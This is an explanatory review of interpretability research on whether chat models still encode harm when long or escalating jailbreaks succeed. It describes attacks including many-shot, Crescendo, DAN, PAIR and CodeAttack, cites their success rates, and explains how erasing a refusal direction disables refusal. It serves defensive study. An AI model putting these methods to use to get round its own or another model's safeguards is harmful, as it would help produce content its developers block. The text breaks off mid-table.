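# Whether language models still recognize harmful requests late in long jailbreak contexts

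## What is a long jailbreak context, and how is recognition measured?

Companies train chat assistants built on large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for weapon instructions or the text of a scam. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets the model to give an answer it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks are a few sentences long, while others include thousands of words before the harmful request. Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model when these long jailbreaks succeed.

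Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, asked a small chat model to write a phishing email, which tricks its reader into following a dangerous link. The model, a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra training against jailbreaks, declined in one sentence and offered to help with something else. When the researchers worked toward the same email over several turns, the model wrote it. An automated form of the attack produced the email in 75 percent of attempts on this model and 83.3 percent on the ordinary version.

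When a model stops refusing, it may have failed to recognize the request as harmful (recognition failure), or it may have recognized the request as harmful and complied anyway (disregard). Here, a model recognizes a request as harmful if it computes something that separates harmful from harmless requests and that can affect its behavior. These terms don't imply experience or conscious choice. Some cases may fall between recognition failure and disregard, since an internal signal can weaken without vanishing.

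Recognition failure and disregard need different repairs. After a recognition failure, a developer has to restore the recognition, for instance by training on long conversations, or leave the judgment to a separate classifier. Under disregard, the model still recognizes the harm, but that recognition no longer controls its answer. *HARC* (2026) proposes to fix disregard with training that ties a model's internal marker of harmfulness to its marker of refusal.

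*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) offers some evidence that equally compliant models can need different repairs, though its experiments altered the models' weights and did not use long contexts. Kabir and Tiganj made two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that complied with almost any harmful request. They trained one version on harmful answers and the other with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. When asked, the reinforcement-learning versions still rated harmful requests as policy violations, while the versions trained on harmful answers mostly did not. Kabir and Tiganj then told each model to reflect on safety before answering. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the reinforcement-learning version of Qwen fell from 5.00 to 1.00, while the other Qwen version fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. This difference would be expected if a reminder works only when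 the model still recognizes harmful requests. But the two Llama versions fell by about the same amount, from 5.00 to 2.70 for the reinforcement-learning version and from 4.9 to 2.5 for the one trained on harmful answers.

### Many-shot and escalation jailbreaks

A many-shot jailbreak is a prompt that places many examples of an assistant answering harmful questions before the real harmful request. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with hundreds of such examples. According to Anthropic's own summary, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a model still refuses after a handful of examples but answers after a very large number (the tests went up to 256), and success grows with the number of examples. The attack only works on models that accept long prompts. At the start of 2023 a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay;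 a year later some could take in a million. Anthropic explains the effect by in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

In an escalation jailbreak, the attacker moves in small steps from innocent questions to a harmful one. The phishing email came from Crescendo, an attack of this kind that builds each new question on the model's earlier replies. *THRD* (2026), a paper on defences, describes such attacks as gradually accumulating partial compliance.

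Short jailbreaks usually change the request itself or the text immediately around it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) studies roleplay attacks in which a persona and a scenario surround a harmful request that is still stated openly. A many-shot jailbreak can state the final request plainly and rely on the mass of text before it to sway the model. In an escalation jailbreak, the last message may look harmless when read alone because it refers to earlier turns. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) describes harmfulness that spreads over individually benign turns. To recognize a harmful request after many examples, the model has to treat it as it would treat the same request alone, while after an escalation it has to piece together the harmful meaning from several turns. A result about one kind of jailbreak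 therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

Defences that work against short attacks do not reliably work against multi-turn ones either. In its developers' tests, the extra training in the phishing example, known as circuit breakers, cut the average success rate of a range of unfamiliar short attacks to 3.8 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated Crescendo conversations on ten harmful goals had a success rate of 54.2 percent against a model with this training.

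### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and in Llama-3-8B-Instruct it has 4,096 numbers.

Each layer does two things. An attention step brings information from other tokens into the current one, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the attention step for the token at position i as

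x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

The hidden state of token i can depend only on tokens up to i. Designers impose this limit because the model learns by predicting the next token, and a state that could draw on later tokens would already contain the answer. The limit holds across layers because the second-layer state of token i depends only on first-layer states up to i, which themselves depend only on tokens up to i, and the same applies at every higher layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that hidden states are the only channel through which a model's components communicate across layers and positions, so later tokens have no other way to affect the state of token i.

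The hidden state at the last word of a request can reflect any earlier text but no later text, so the model's answer cannot influence it. The same request has a different hidden state when 200 examples precede it than when a user asks it alone. In an escalation, the state at the end of the second message is the same whether the conversation later turns harmful or stays innocent.

Researchers usually look for the harmfulness signal, the part of a hidden state that separates harmful from harmless requests whatever the model then does, at the end of request, which is the last token of the user's message. They usually look for the refusal signal, the part that separates requests the model will refuse from those it will answer, at the end of prompt. This is the short run of template tokens after the user's message that mark where the assistant's reply begins. Work on short prompts found that the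 two signals are partly separate. Without that separation, it would be hard even to define disregard, in which a model recognizes that a request is harmful but answers it anyway. The separation also means that a change in the refusal signal doesn't establish a change in the harmfulness signal. For example, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that harmful examples push a request's hidden state away from the region associated with refusal, but this leaves open whether the harmfulness signal moved as well.

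### Turning a hidden state into a score

The simplest way to find a signal is to compare averages. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the hidden states at one position and layer, and subtracts:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This difference-of-means vector gives a direction: it points from the typical harmless state toward the typical harmful one. To score a new hidden state h, the researcher projects it on v:

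score = (h · v) / |v|

As a toy example, suppose each state has only two numbers, the harmful mean is (4, 3), and the harmless mean is (1, −1). The difference between the means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Projected onto v, the harmful mean scores 4.8 and the harmless mean scores −0.2, so the midpoint is 2.3. A new state (2, 3) scores 3.6, which puts it on the harmful side. The state (−2, 6) also scores 3.6, although it is far from (2, 3). Projection ignores movement at right angles to v, and a long context may cause a lot of such movement.

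The direction also encodes any other differences between the two sets. If the harmful requests are mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, v will partly encode chemistry. Chowdhury and colleagues guard against this by pairing each harmful request with a benign one that has the same topic, grammatical form and requested output.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a property, here harmfulness, from hidden states. A common kind, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum to a probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on labelled examples, so a probe can use differences that comparing two averages would miss. Some probes are small neural networks, such as those of Bullwinkel and colleagues, which classified hidden states from unseen short examples with at least 99.7 percent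 accuracy.

Researchers often report how well scores separate two groups as the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three harmful requests score 5, 4 and 2, and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. If a long context lowers all six scores by 3, the AUROC is still 0.89 because the order hasn't changed. But a detector with a fixed cut-off of 2.5 would go from catching two of the three harmful requests to catching none.

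Some of the central dispute over escalation could come from the choice of measure and token alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the share of tokens in the model's answer that a probe classifies as harmful, which depends on a cut-off. This share tends to fall as the conversation lengthens, and they suggest that the model represents its harmful answer as benign, which would be a failure of recognition. Husieva and Alvarez report AUROC at the end of the request. They find that it rises over the turns and conclude that the attacks do not work by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

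Attack success rate measures behaviour, as the fraction of attacks that a human or automatic judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that rates from different studies often cannot be validly compared, because the studies differ in what counts as success and in how many tries each attack gets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated harmful requests several times with no attack applied. A check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100 percent, while a language model that graded the answers gave 50 percent. A rate also needs a baseline from plain prompts. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that eight openly available models gave unsafe responses to 11.08 percent of plain prompts and 18.65 percent of prompts under single-turn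 attack, so the attacks added 7.57 percentage points. A lax judge is a problem for studies of recognition because it fills the sample of "successful" jailbreaks with evasive or useless answers, in which there is no compliance to explain.

### What readouts, questions and interventions can show

Even a carefully measured attack success rate cannot show whether a model complied because it failed to recognize a request as harmful or recognized the harm and complied anyway. Researchers use three kinds of evidence that can help distinguish these cases.

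An internal readout applies a direction or a probe to the model's hidden states during the attack. It can show that information about harmfulness is present, but not that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the problem to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes on earlier language models recovered linguistic properties that the models could not use for their task.

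A probe can also miss information that is present in the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied a model with a planted trigger, three Latin words that switch its output from English to French. Probes classified the hidden state as English through much of the middle and later layers, but corrupting that state at any layer stopped the switch. The hidden state therefore carried the information in a form the probes could not detect. A probe that detects no harmfulness late in a long context could be missing it in the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their own probes may respond to some other difference between short examples and long conversations.

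Readouts also raise the question of what counts as recognition. By one standard, a system represents information only if it uses that information for the task at hand. Applied strictly, this means a model cannot recognize that a request is harmful and then disregard it, because a signal with no effect on the answer would not count as recognition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the standard to a single task makes such attributions less general and less explanatory. A looser standard suits this question better. The signal should affect the model's behaviour in some setting, such as its refusal of the same request asked alone, even if it has no effect after a long context.

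Self-classification means asking the model whether a request or an answer is harmful. It needs no access to hidden states, so it works on commercial models too. Kabir and Tiganj used it by asking their altered models to rate requests for policy violation, need for refusal and actionable harm. A correct rating shows that the model can make the judgment when asked, but not that it had made the judgment when it complied, because the question adds new tokens and the model computes new hidden states from them. A wrong rating is also ambiguous, because the model may encode the right judgment without expressing it in its answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that models can encode the direction of a cause internally while their yes-or-no answers fail to express it.

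In an intervention, researchers change a model's hidden states while it runs and record how its answer changes. Arditi and colleagues used two edits. One adds a direction to the hidden state, h + v. The other erases it, h − (h · u)u, where u is v scaled to length 1; in the toy example this turns (2, 3) into (−0.16, 0.12), which scores 0. Across 13 open chat models, erasing one direction largely disabled refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. This shows that the direction influences behaviour, which no readout can show. However, interventions require access to the model's internals, and a strong edit can produce a hidden state that no ordinary prompt would. A refusal that returns after an edit also fits both explanations, since the edit may have supplied a missing harmfulness signal or strengthened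 one that the model had computed but not acted on. Telling these apart also requires a trustworthy readout from before the edit.

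## Do models encode harmfulness separately from refusal?

A model can disregard harm it has recognized only if recognition and refusal are separate inside the model, but the first influential work on refusal did not separate them. Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions by taking the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at every layer and every template token after the request. They kept the direction that best controlled refusal when they erased or added it.

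This showed that the direction controls refusal but left open what it represents. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so "harmful minus harmless" and "refused minus answered" are almost the same subtraction. Many researchers nevertheless took the direction to mean "harmful" and measured harmfulness by a hidden state's similarity to it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a study of refusal across languages, computes the direction the same way and also calls it a one-dimensional encoding of harmfulness. It then uses that one direction to test both whether harmfulness is readable from the hidden states and what changes refusal.

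During a jailbreak, a lower score on a direction that represents harmfulness would suggest that the model failed to recognize the harm, while a lower score on a direction that represents the intention to refuse only reflects the fact that the model complied.

### One request read at two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. They first observed that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens that follow a user's message were removed. Removing these tokens cannot change the hidden state at the end of the request, because that state doesn't depend on later tokens. The model therefore kept whatever it had worked out about the request by its last word, even though it often no longer refused. Zhao and colleagues inferred that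 refusal forms at the template tokens, at least in some cases. The observation is only suggestive, since a chat model without its template is also working in a format unlike the one it was trained on.

They then compared the hidden states at the end of request and at the end of prompt, where they read the very last template token. To do so they sorted plain requests, with no jailbreak wording, into four groups:

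- harmful requests that the model refused
- harmless requests that the model accepted
- harmful requests that the model accepted
- harmless requests that the model refused

In the first two groups, the model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, as its developers intended. The hidden states from these groups form two reference clusters. The last two groups, in which the model accepts harmful requests or refuses harmless ones, help show what a token encodes. An accepted harmful request should lie near the refused harmful ones if the token mainly encodes harmfulness, and near the accepted harmless ones if it mainly encodes the model's decision.

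To measure this, the researchers used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The score of a hidden state h is its similarity to the refused harmful cluster minus its similarity to the accepted harmless cluster. Writing H and B for the centres of the two clusters at the same token and layer,

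s(h) = cos(h, H) − cos(h, B)

With the toy means used earlier, H = (4, 3) and B = (1, −1), the state (2, 3) scores 0.94 − (−0.20) = 1.14, and the state (1, −2) scores −0.18 − 0.95 = −1.13. A positive score means the state is nearer the refused harmful cluster. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* interprets the score as the model's "belief" about harmfulness at the end of the request and its "belief" about refusal at the end of the prompt, but in both places the score only measures which cluster is nearer.

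The two informative groups changed sides between the two tokens:

| Requests | Nearer cluster at the end of request | Nearer cluster at the end of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

So the states grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by behaviour at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also scored the neighbouring tokens, including all the other template tokens, averaging over the middle layers. The last token of the request was the only one where both informative groups fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model tested. Reading the state a token or two away may therefore give a mixture of the two signals.

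Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the clustering. The states at the end of the prompt might still encode harmfulness, but incorrectly. The model would then accept some harmful requests because it had misjudged them as harmless by that point, and refuse some harmless ones it had misjudged as harmful. The clustering cannot rule this out, because misjudging a harmful request as harmless and deciding to comply with it would put the state in the same place.

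There is also evidence that some of the harmfulness signal remains at the end of the prompt. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe on the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process. The model refused 59 percent of these requests, compared with 8 percent of ordinary harmless ones. But the probe gave the dangerous-sounding requests an average harm score of 0.23, compared with 0.98 for harmful requests. A probe can detect a weaker signal, while simple clustering mostly reflects the strongest one, so the two reading positions are best understood as the places where the harmfulness and refusal signals each dominate.

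### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues tested what each direction does by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's hidden states. They computed the harmfulness direction from the cluster centres at the end of the request and the refusal direction from those at the end of the prompt. When they added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refused them. Adding the refusal direction also causes refusals, so a refusal can't show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal.

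The reply inversion task avoids this problem by changing what a refusal-like word means. The researchers append a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answers reverse the usual pattern, in which a harmful request gets a negative reply and a harmless one gets a positive reply.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the task with a user who wants to make a cake. The unsteered model answers "No", since baking a cake is harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", as if baking a cake were harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally leaves the answer at "No".

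The second example uses a request for a weapon, to which the unsteered model answers "Certainly", meaning that the request is harmful. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "No", and so does adding the refusal direction. The effect of adding the refusal direction is perhaps the most informative of the four results, because the answer should have stayed "Certainly" if that direction made the model judge the request more harmful. Instead, the model gave a refusal-like word, even though "No" in this task means that the request is harmless.

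This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the hidden states while keeping the request and the question fixed. The harmfulness direction produces the opposite of a refusal word in this task, but it leads to refusals on ordinary requests. A change in how the model assesses the request explains both effects, whereas a general push toward refusal words or agreeable words would explain only one.

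The task leaves several things open, including what "refusal" means. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that a model that says "No" has answered the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. In reply, an author confirmed that the refusal rate in this task is the rate of "No" answers, and suggested that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level by triggering words the model has learned to use when refusing. The author expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No". Whether models have any deeper representation of declining remains unresolved.

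The test also measures the harmfulness direction's effect only when someone adds it and asks the model about harm. The direction may have less influence on whether the model refuses a request when no one adds it or asks about harm.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a similar test on two newer models, with mixed results. Adding the harm direction reversed 33 percent of judgments on Qwen2.5-14B and 23 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama result did not hold up in a stricter version of the test, which also steered the model with random directions of the same length. In that version, the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly toward "safe". The Qwen result supports Zhao and colleagues' finding, although two thirds of the answers didn't flip. Because the effect failed to hold up in Llama, it can't be assumed for every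 chat model.

### How far apart are the two directions?

Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1 for Llama 2, an angle of about 84 degrees. A hidden state can therefore move far along one direction while barely changing its projection on the other, as disregard would require.

Other studies have found similar numbers. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harm direction in a multilingual model with the change in the hidden state that accompanies a refusal, and found a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. The two also differed in timing, with harm readable in the middle of the network and the refusal change growing from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

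However, the cosine between the two directions depends heavily on where one measures it. *HARC* computed both directions for Llama-3.1-8B from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token. The directions were closely aligned in the middle layers, especially around layer 12, and diverged in layers 20 to 28. The same general pattern appeared in five model families. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 could reasonably conclude that harmfulness and refusal were one signal. The choice of token matters as much. Reblitz-Richardson read both directions in GPT-OSS-20B at the end of the request, after rescaling the hidden states, and found a cosine of 0.977. This is weak evidence about the model, because the two directions came from largely the same comparison of prompts.

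A low cosine can also come from the choice of prompts. Kwon found a cosine of about 0.1 between a direction for harmful content and one for refusal behaviour, and took it as a sign that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm, but later withdrew that interpretation. The test set contained many harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and the model refused many of them, so the "refusal" direction partly reflected alarming words. When Kwon used harmful requests without such words, Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused all of them, so refusal in that model mainly tracked harm.

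Kwon's correction applies to one of the two informative groups in the clustering experiment, the refused harmless requests, because alarming words could explain some of those refusals. It doesn't apply to the accepted harmful requests or explain the reply inversion results.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) showed that orthogonality alone does not guarantee that two directions stay independent when someone intervenes on the model. Later layers transform the hidden state nonlinearly, so a change along one direction in an early layer can become a change along another in later layers. In Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments, for example, the harmfulness and refusal directions are almost orthogonal in Llama 2, yet adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse.

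Recognizing harmfulness, then, normally contributes to refusal. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) disabled the attention heads it had identified as carrying out refusal, then amplified the recognition signal up to twentyfold. Refusal did not return, as we would expect if those heads are the main route from recognition to refusal. But the experiment broke that route deliberately, so it doesn't show how often ordinary prompts break it.

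The reverse test removes refusal and checks whether the model can still make accurate judgments. Reblitz-Richardson ran it on moral judgment, which is broader than the harmfulness signal and only partly overlaps with it. In OLMo-3-7B, erasing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25 percent to zero, while accuracy on moral judgments barely changed (73 percent against 75). In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of edit cut accuracy from 75 percent to 60.4 percent, while erasing random directions left it at about 74.7 percent. So refusal and moral judgment are more entangled in Llama-3.1-8B than in OLMo-3, and Llama-3.1-8B is also the model where the reply inversion result did not hold up.

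Where models do encode harmfulness separately from refusal, the reason may be that they learn much of what they know about right and wrong from their training text, and developers later add a refusal mechanism that draws on only part of that knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson traced when each representation appeared in OLMo-3, using versions its developer had saved throughout training and released. The directions for moral content were nearly in their final form by the end of pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text. The refusal direction in the finished chat model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart from before chat training.

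Harmfulness and refusal may each have more than one direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes earlier work that extracted separate refusal directions for eleven categories of request in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along any of them caused refusal about equally well, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased the refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that their harmfulness directions may vary by category of risk, while their refusal directions were more consistent. A single harmfulness direction, averaged over many categories, could therefore miss a kind of harm that the model does represent.

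### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues next scored short jailbreak prompts at both tokens. At the end of the prompt, the scores were negative overall, like those of requests the model accepts. At the end of the request, some kinds of jailbreak still scored high for harmfulness, which is consistent with the model recognizing the harm but disregarding it. This result covers only certain jailbreak methods, and other short attacks lower the harmfulness signal too.

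Zhao and colleagues found the same split after malicious fine-tuning, which retrains a model to accept harmful requests. The models' behaviour changed, but the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same. This seems to conflict with the results of Kabir and Tiganj, whose models, after training on harmful answers, mostly stopped rating harmful requests as policy violations. The two studies used different models and training, which may explain the discrepancy. Another possible explanation is that Zhao and colleagues read hidden states, while Kabir and Tiganj asked the models for a rating. Fine-tuning could change the ratings while leaving an internal signal in place.

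If the harmfulness signal remains when refusal fails, a developer can read it directly. Zhao and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called Latent Guard. It takes the hidden state of the model handling the request and classifies the request as harmful or harmless according to which cluster that state is nearer to. It doesn't use the model's answer. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content, on three kinds of successful jailbreak: adversarial suffixes (strings of text optimized to prevent refusal), persuasion and prompt templates.

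Latent Guard did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better. Its largest reported advantage was on persuasion prompts with Qwen2, where it classified 75 percent correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified only 17.8 percent correctly. Qwen2 had complied with all of these prompts, so in three quarters of cases it complied even though its hidden state was still on the harmful side of Latent Guard's boundary. For the remaining quarter, Qwen2 may not have encoded the prompts as harmful, or the detector may have put the boundary in the wrong place.

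Zhao and colleagues also tested Latent Guard on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, because a detector could score perfectly on successful jailbreaks by flagging everything. Latent Guard did well on these requests too, so it was probably not just detecting caution or a readiness to refuse.

### Short prompts to open models

Zhao and colleagues drew all their evidence from short, single prompts to small open models. Model size is the less worrying limit, since *HARC* extended its analysis to a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

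Length matters more for many-shot and escalation jailbreaks. Both reference clusters come from requests with no preceding text. After thousands of tokens of other text, a hidden state could be far from both clusters, and the score would still place it nearer to one of them. In an escalation, the hidden state at the final token would also have to encode whether the conversation as a whole is harmful, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

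## What happens to the harmfulness signal in short jailbreaks?

In studies of short jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal falls in some attacks and stays strong in others, and in one kind of attack it cannot change at all. Short jailbreaks are therefore not a simple baseline for long ones. If they all left the signal intact, a weak signal after hundreds of examples would suggest that the long context had a new effect.

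### Successful jailbreaks often lower the signal

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each chat model, they analysed mainly the types that worked well. The paper's first version, from 2024, covered four models that were fairly easy to jailbreak, and the 2026 version added three Llama models with stronger safety training.

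The harmfulness direction was the difference between the average hidden states of harmful questions and those of harmless versions, which ChatGPT wrote using most of the same words. In most models, hidden states at the end of the request had a lower cosine similarity to this direction in successful jailbreak prompts than in the same kind of request without a jailbreak. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

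This drop does not fully explain why jailbreaks work, because the attacks that lowered the signal most did not succeed most often. The "distractors" and "poems" attacks tended to lower it most, but on Vicuna 13B, "poems" succeeded on only 33 percent of requests, while the persona attack AIM succeeded on 97 percent. On Qwen1.5 14B, another persona attack lowered the signal relatively little and still succeeded about 96 percent of the time.

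Ball and colleagues also tested whether the drop in the harmfulness signal helps jailbreaks succeed. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average change in the hidden state when the jailbreak was added to a request. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" from the hidden states while the model answered other jailbreak prompts that had previously succeeded. In Vicuna 13B, the success rate fell from 100 percent to about 2 percent. When they removed the harmfulness direction from the vector before subtracting it, the success rate fell only to 48 percent, compared with 66 percent for a random vector. So in this model much of the effect came from restoring the harmfulness signal, but the rest of the vector also seems to have contributed. In MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness direction made almost no difference (4.5 percent against 6.6). Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the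 harmfulness signal is a central mechanism in almost all the models, but not the only one.

It is less certain that Ball and colleagues' direction represents harmfulness alone. The 2024 version of their paper describes the last instruction token as the "end of instruction" tag, which is a template token. The refusal signal tends to dominate at template tokens, so a lower score there could partly mean that the model was no longer going to refuse. Aware of this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the instruction tokens. They reached similar conclusions, though the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

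### A lower score can leave the difference intact

The comparison also covers only harmful requests. A jailbreak might lower the scores of harmful and harmless requests by the same amount. A later layer that compared requests within the same context could then still distinguish them.

This may explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. Ball and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues found that a Vicuna model could still distinguish harmful from harmless instructions under two types of jailbreak. Both findings can be true because the earlier one concerns the separation between harmful and harmless instructions, while the later one concerns the level of the harmfulness signal.

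Chowdhury and colleagues measured the separation directly in their study of roleplay jailbreaks. They put each harmful request and its matched benign counterpart into the same roleplay. If r is the difference between the average harmful and benign hidden states without the roleplay, and δ is the same difference with it, their score is essentially

ρ = (δ · r) / |r|²

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. If r = (3, 4), a roleplay that shrinks the difference to (1.5, 2) scores 0.5.

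When a roleplay turned a refusal into an answer, the model's internal difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong across the tokens of the request but weakened at the template tokens where the assistant's reply begins. Where the researchers could compare the two outcomes, the difference at those template tokens was weaker when the model stopped refusing than when it still refused. Reversing selected internal changes at those tokens restored refusals. This pattern looks like disregard, since the model still separates harmful from harmless requests but the difference has less effect on the reply.

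### Three attacks with three patterns

The pattern also depends on the attack. *HARC* measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three attacks. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR uses another language model to reword the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as computer code. The table shows the results for successful jailbreaks at layer 27, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are well separated.

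| Attack | Harmfulness signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | Both high |
| PAIR | Below harmless requests | High | Both high |
| CodeAttack | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Both moderate |

DAN fits the disregard explanation, because the model registers the harm while the refusal signal stays low. CodeAttack looks like a recognition failure, at least before the answer begins. PAIR is harder to classify because its low harmfulness signal suggests a recognition failure, but its refusal signal is high and the model still complies. A high refusal signal at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't always produce a refusal. PAIR is also an exception to *HARC*'s general statement that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

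PAIR also rewords the request. *HARC* suggests that these rewordings resemble educational questions, so a lower harmfulness signal may partly be a reasonable response to the new wording. A many-shot jailbreak can leave the final request unchanged, so a drop in the signal there would need a different explanation.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are less clear. CodeAttack again looked harmless before the answer, but *HARC* reports two different results for PAIR. In one analysis, PAIR has moderate to high values on both directions, while in a comparison across layers, its harmfulness value is negative in both models. The three patterns may therefore vary by model and layer as well as by attack.

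### The signals can return during the answer

*HARC* measured the signals during an answer using new directions, computed from hidden states averaged over the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. The harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless replies, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful replies. With DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly as the model wrote. *HARC* argues that they came too late, because the prompt had already steered the model toward complying.

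*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found something similar with a different measure, which compares a hidden state's distances from typical harmless and typical harmful instructions. At the end of the prompt, the hidden states of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of harmless instructions, but they drifted toward the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. They took more than 37 tokens to reach the paper's danger threshold in Llama-2-7B, but reached it almost immediately in Vicuna-7B.

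A signal that appears during the answer is weaker evidence that the model recognized the request as harmful. The hidden states now also encode what the model has written, and harmful instructions in the answer could raise the signal even if the model had misread the request. *HARC* also plots each attack at the token where its signal peaks, which makes the signal's return look stronger than an average over the answer would. Still, if the signal reliably appears within a few dozen tokens, a developer could use it to stop an answer partway through.

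### Training a model to raise both signals

*HARC* used these measurements to design a fine-tuning method, which its authors describe as coupling harmfulness and refusal. Let p_h be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_r the similarity between the hidden state at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the training minimizes

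L = max(0, m − p_h) + max(0, m − p_r)

Here m is a target value, and each term is zero once its signal reaches m. Suppose m is 0.5 and a prompt has a harmfulness signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training pushes the refusal signal up. If the two values were reversed, training would push the harmfulness signal up instead.

For harmless prompts, the training penalizes positive values of either signal. It applies the same kind of loss to the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the model registers the harm only while answering. Two other loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its replies to harmless ones close to those of the original model. The method recomputes the directions every 200 steps because training changes the hidden states.

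*HARC* tested the method on four attacks, including PAIR and CodeAttack. The table compares the method with the original models and with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The last column gives the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Average attack success | CodeAttack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
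| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
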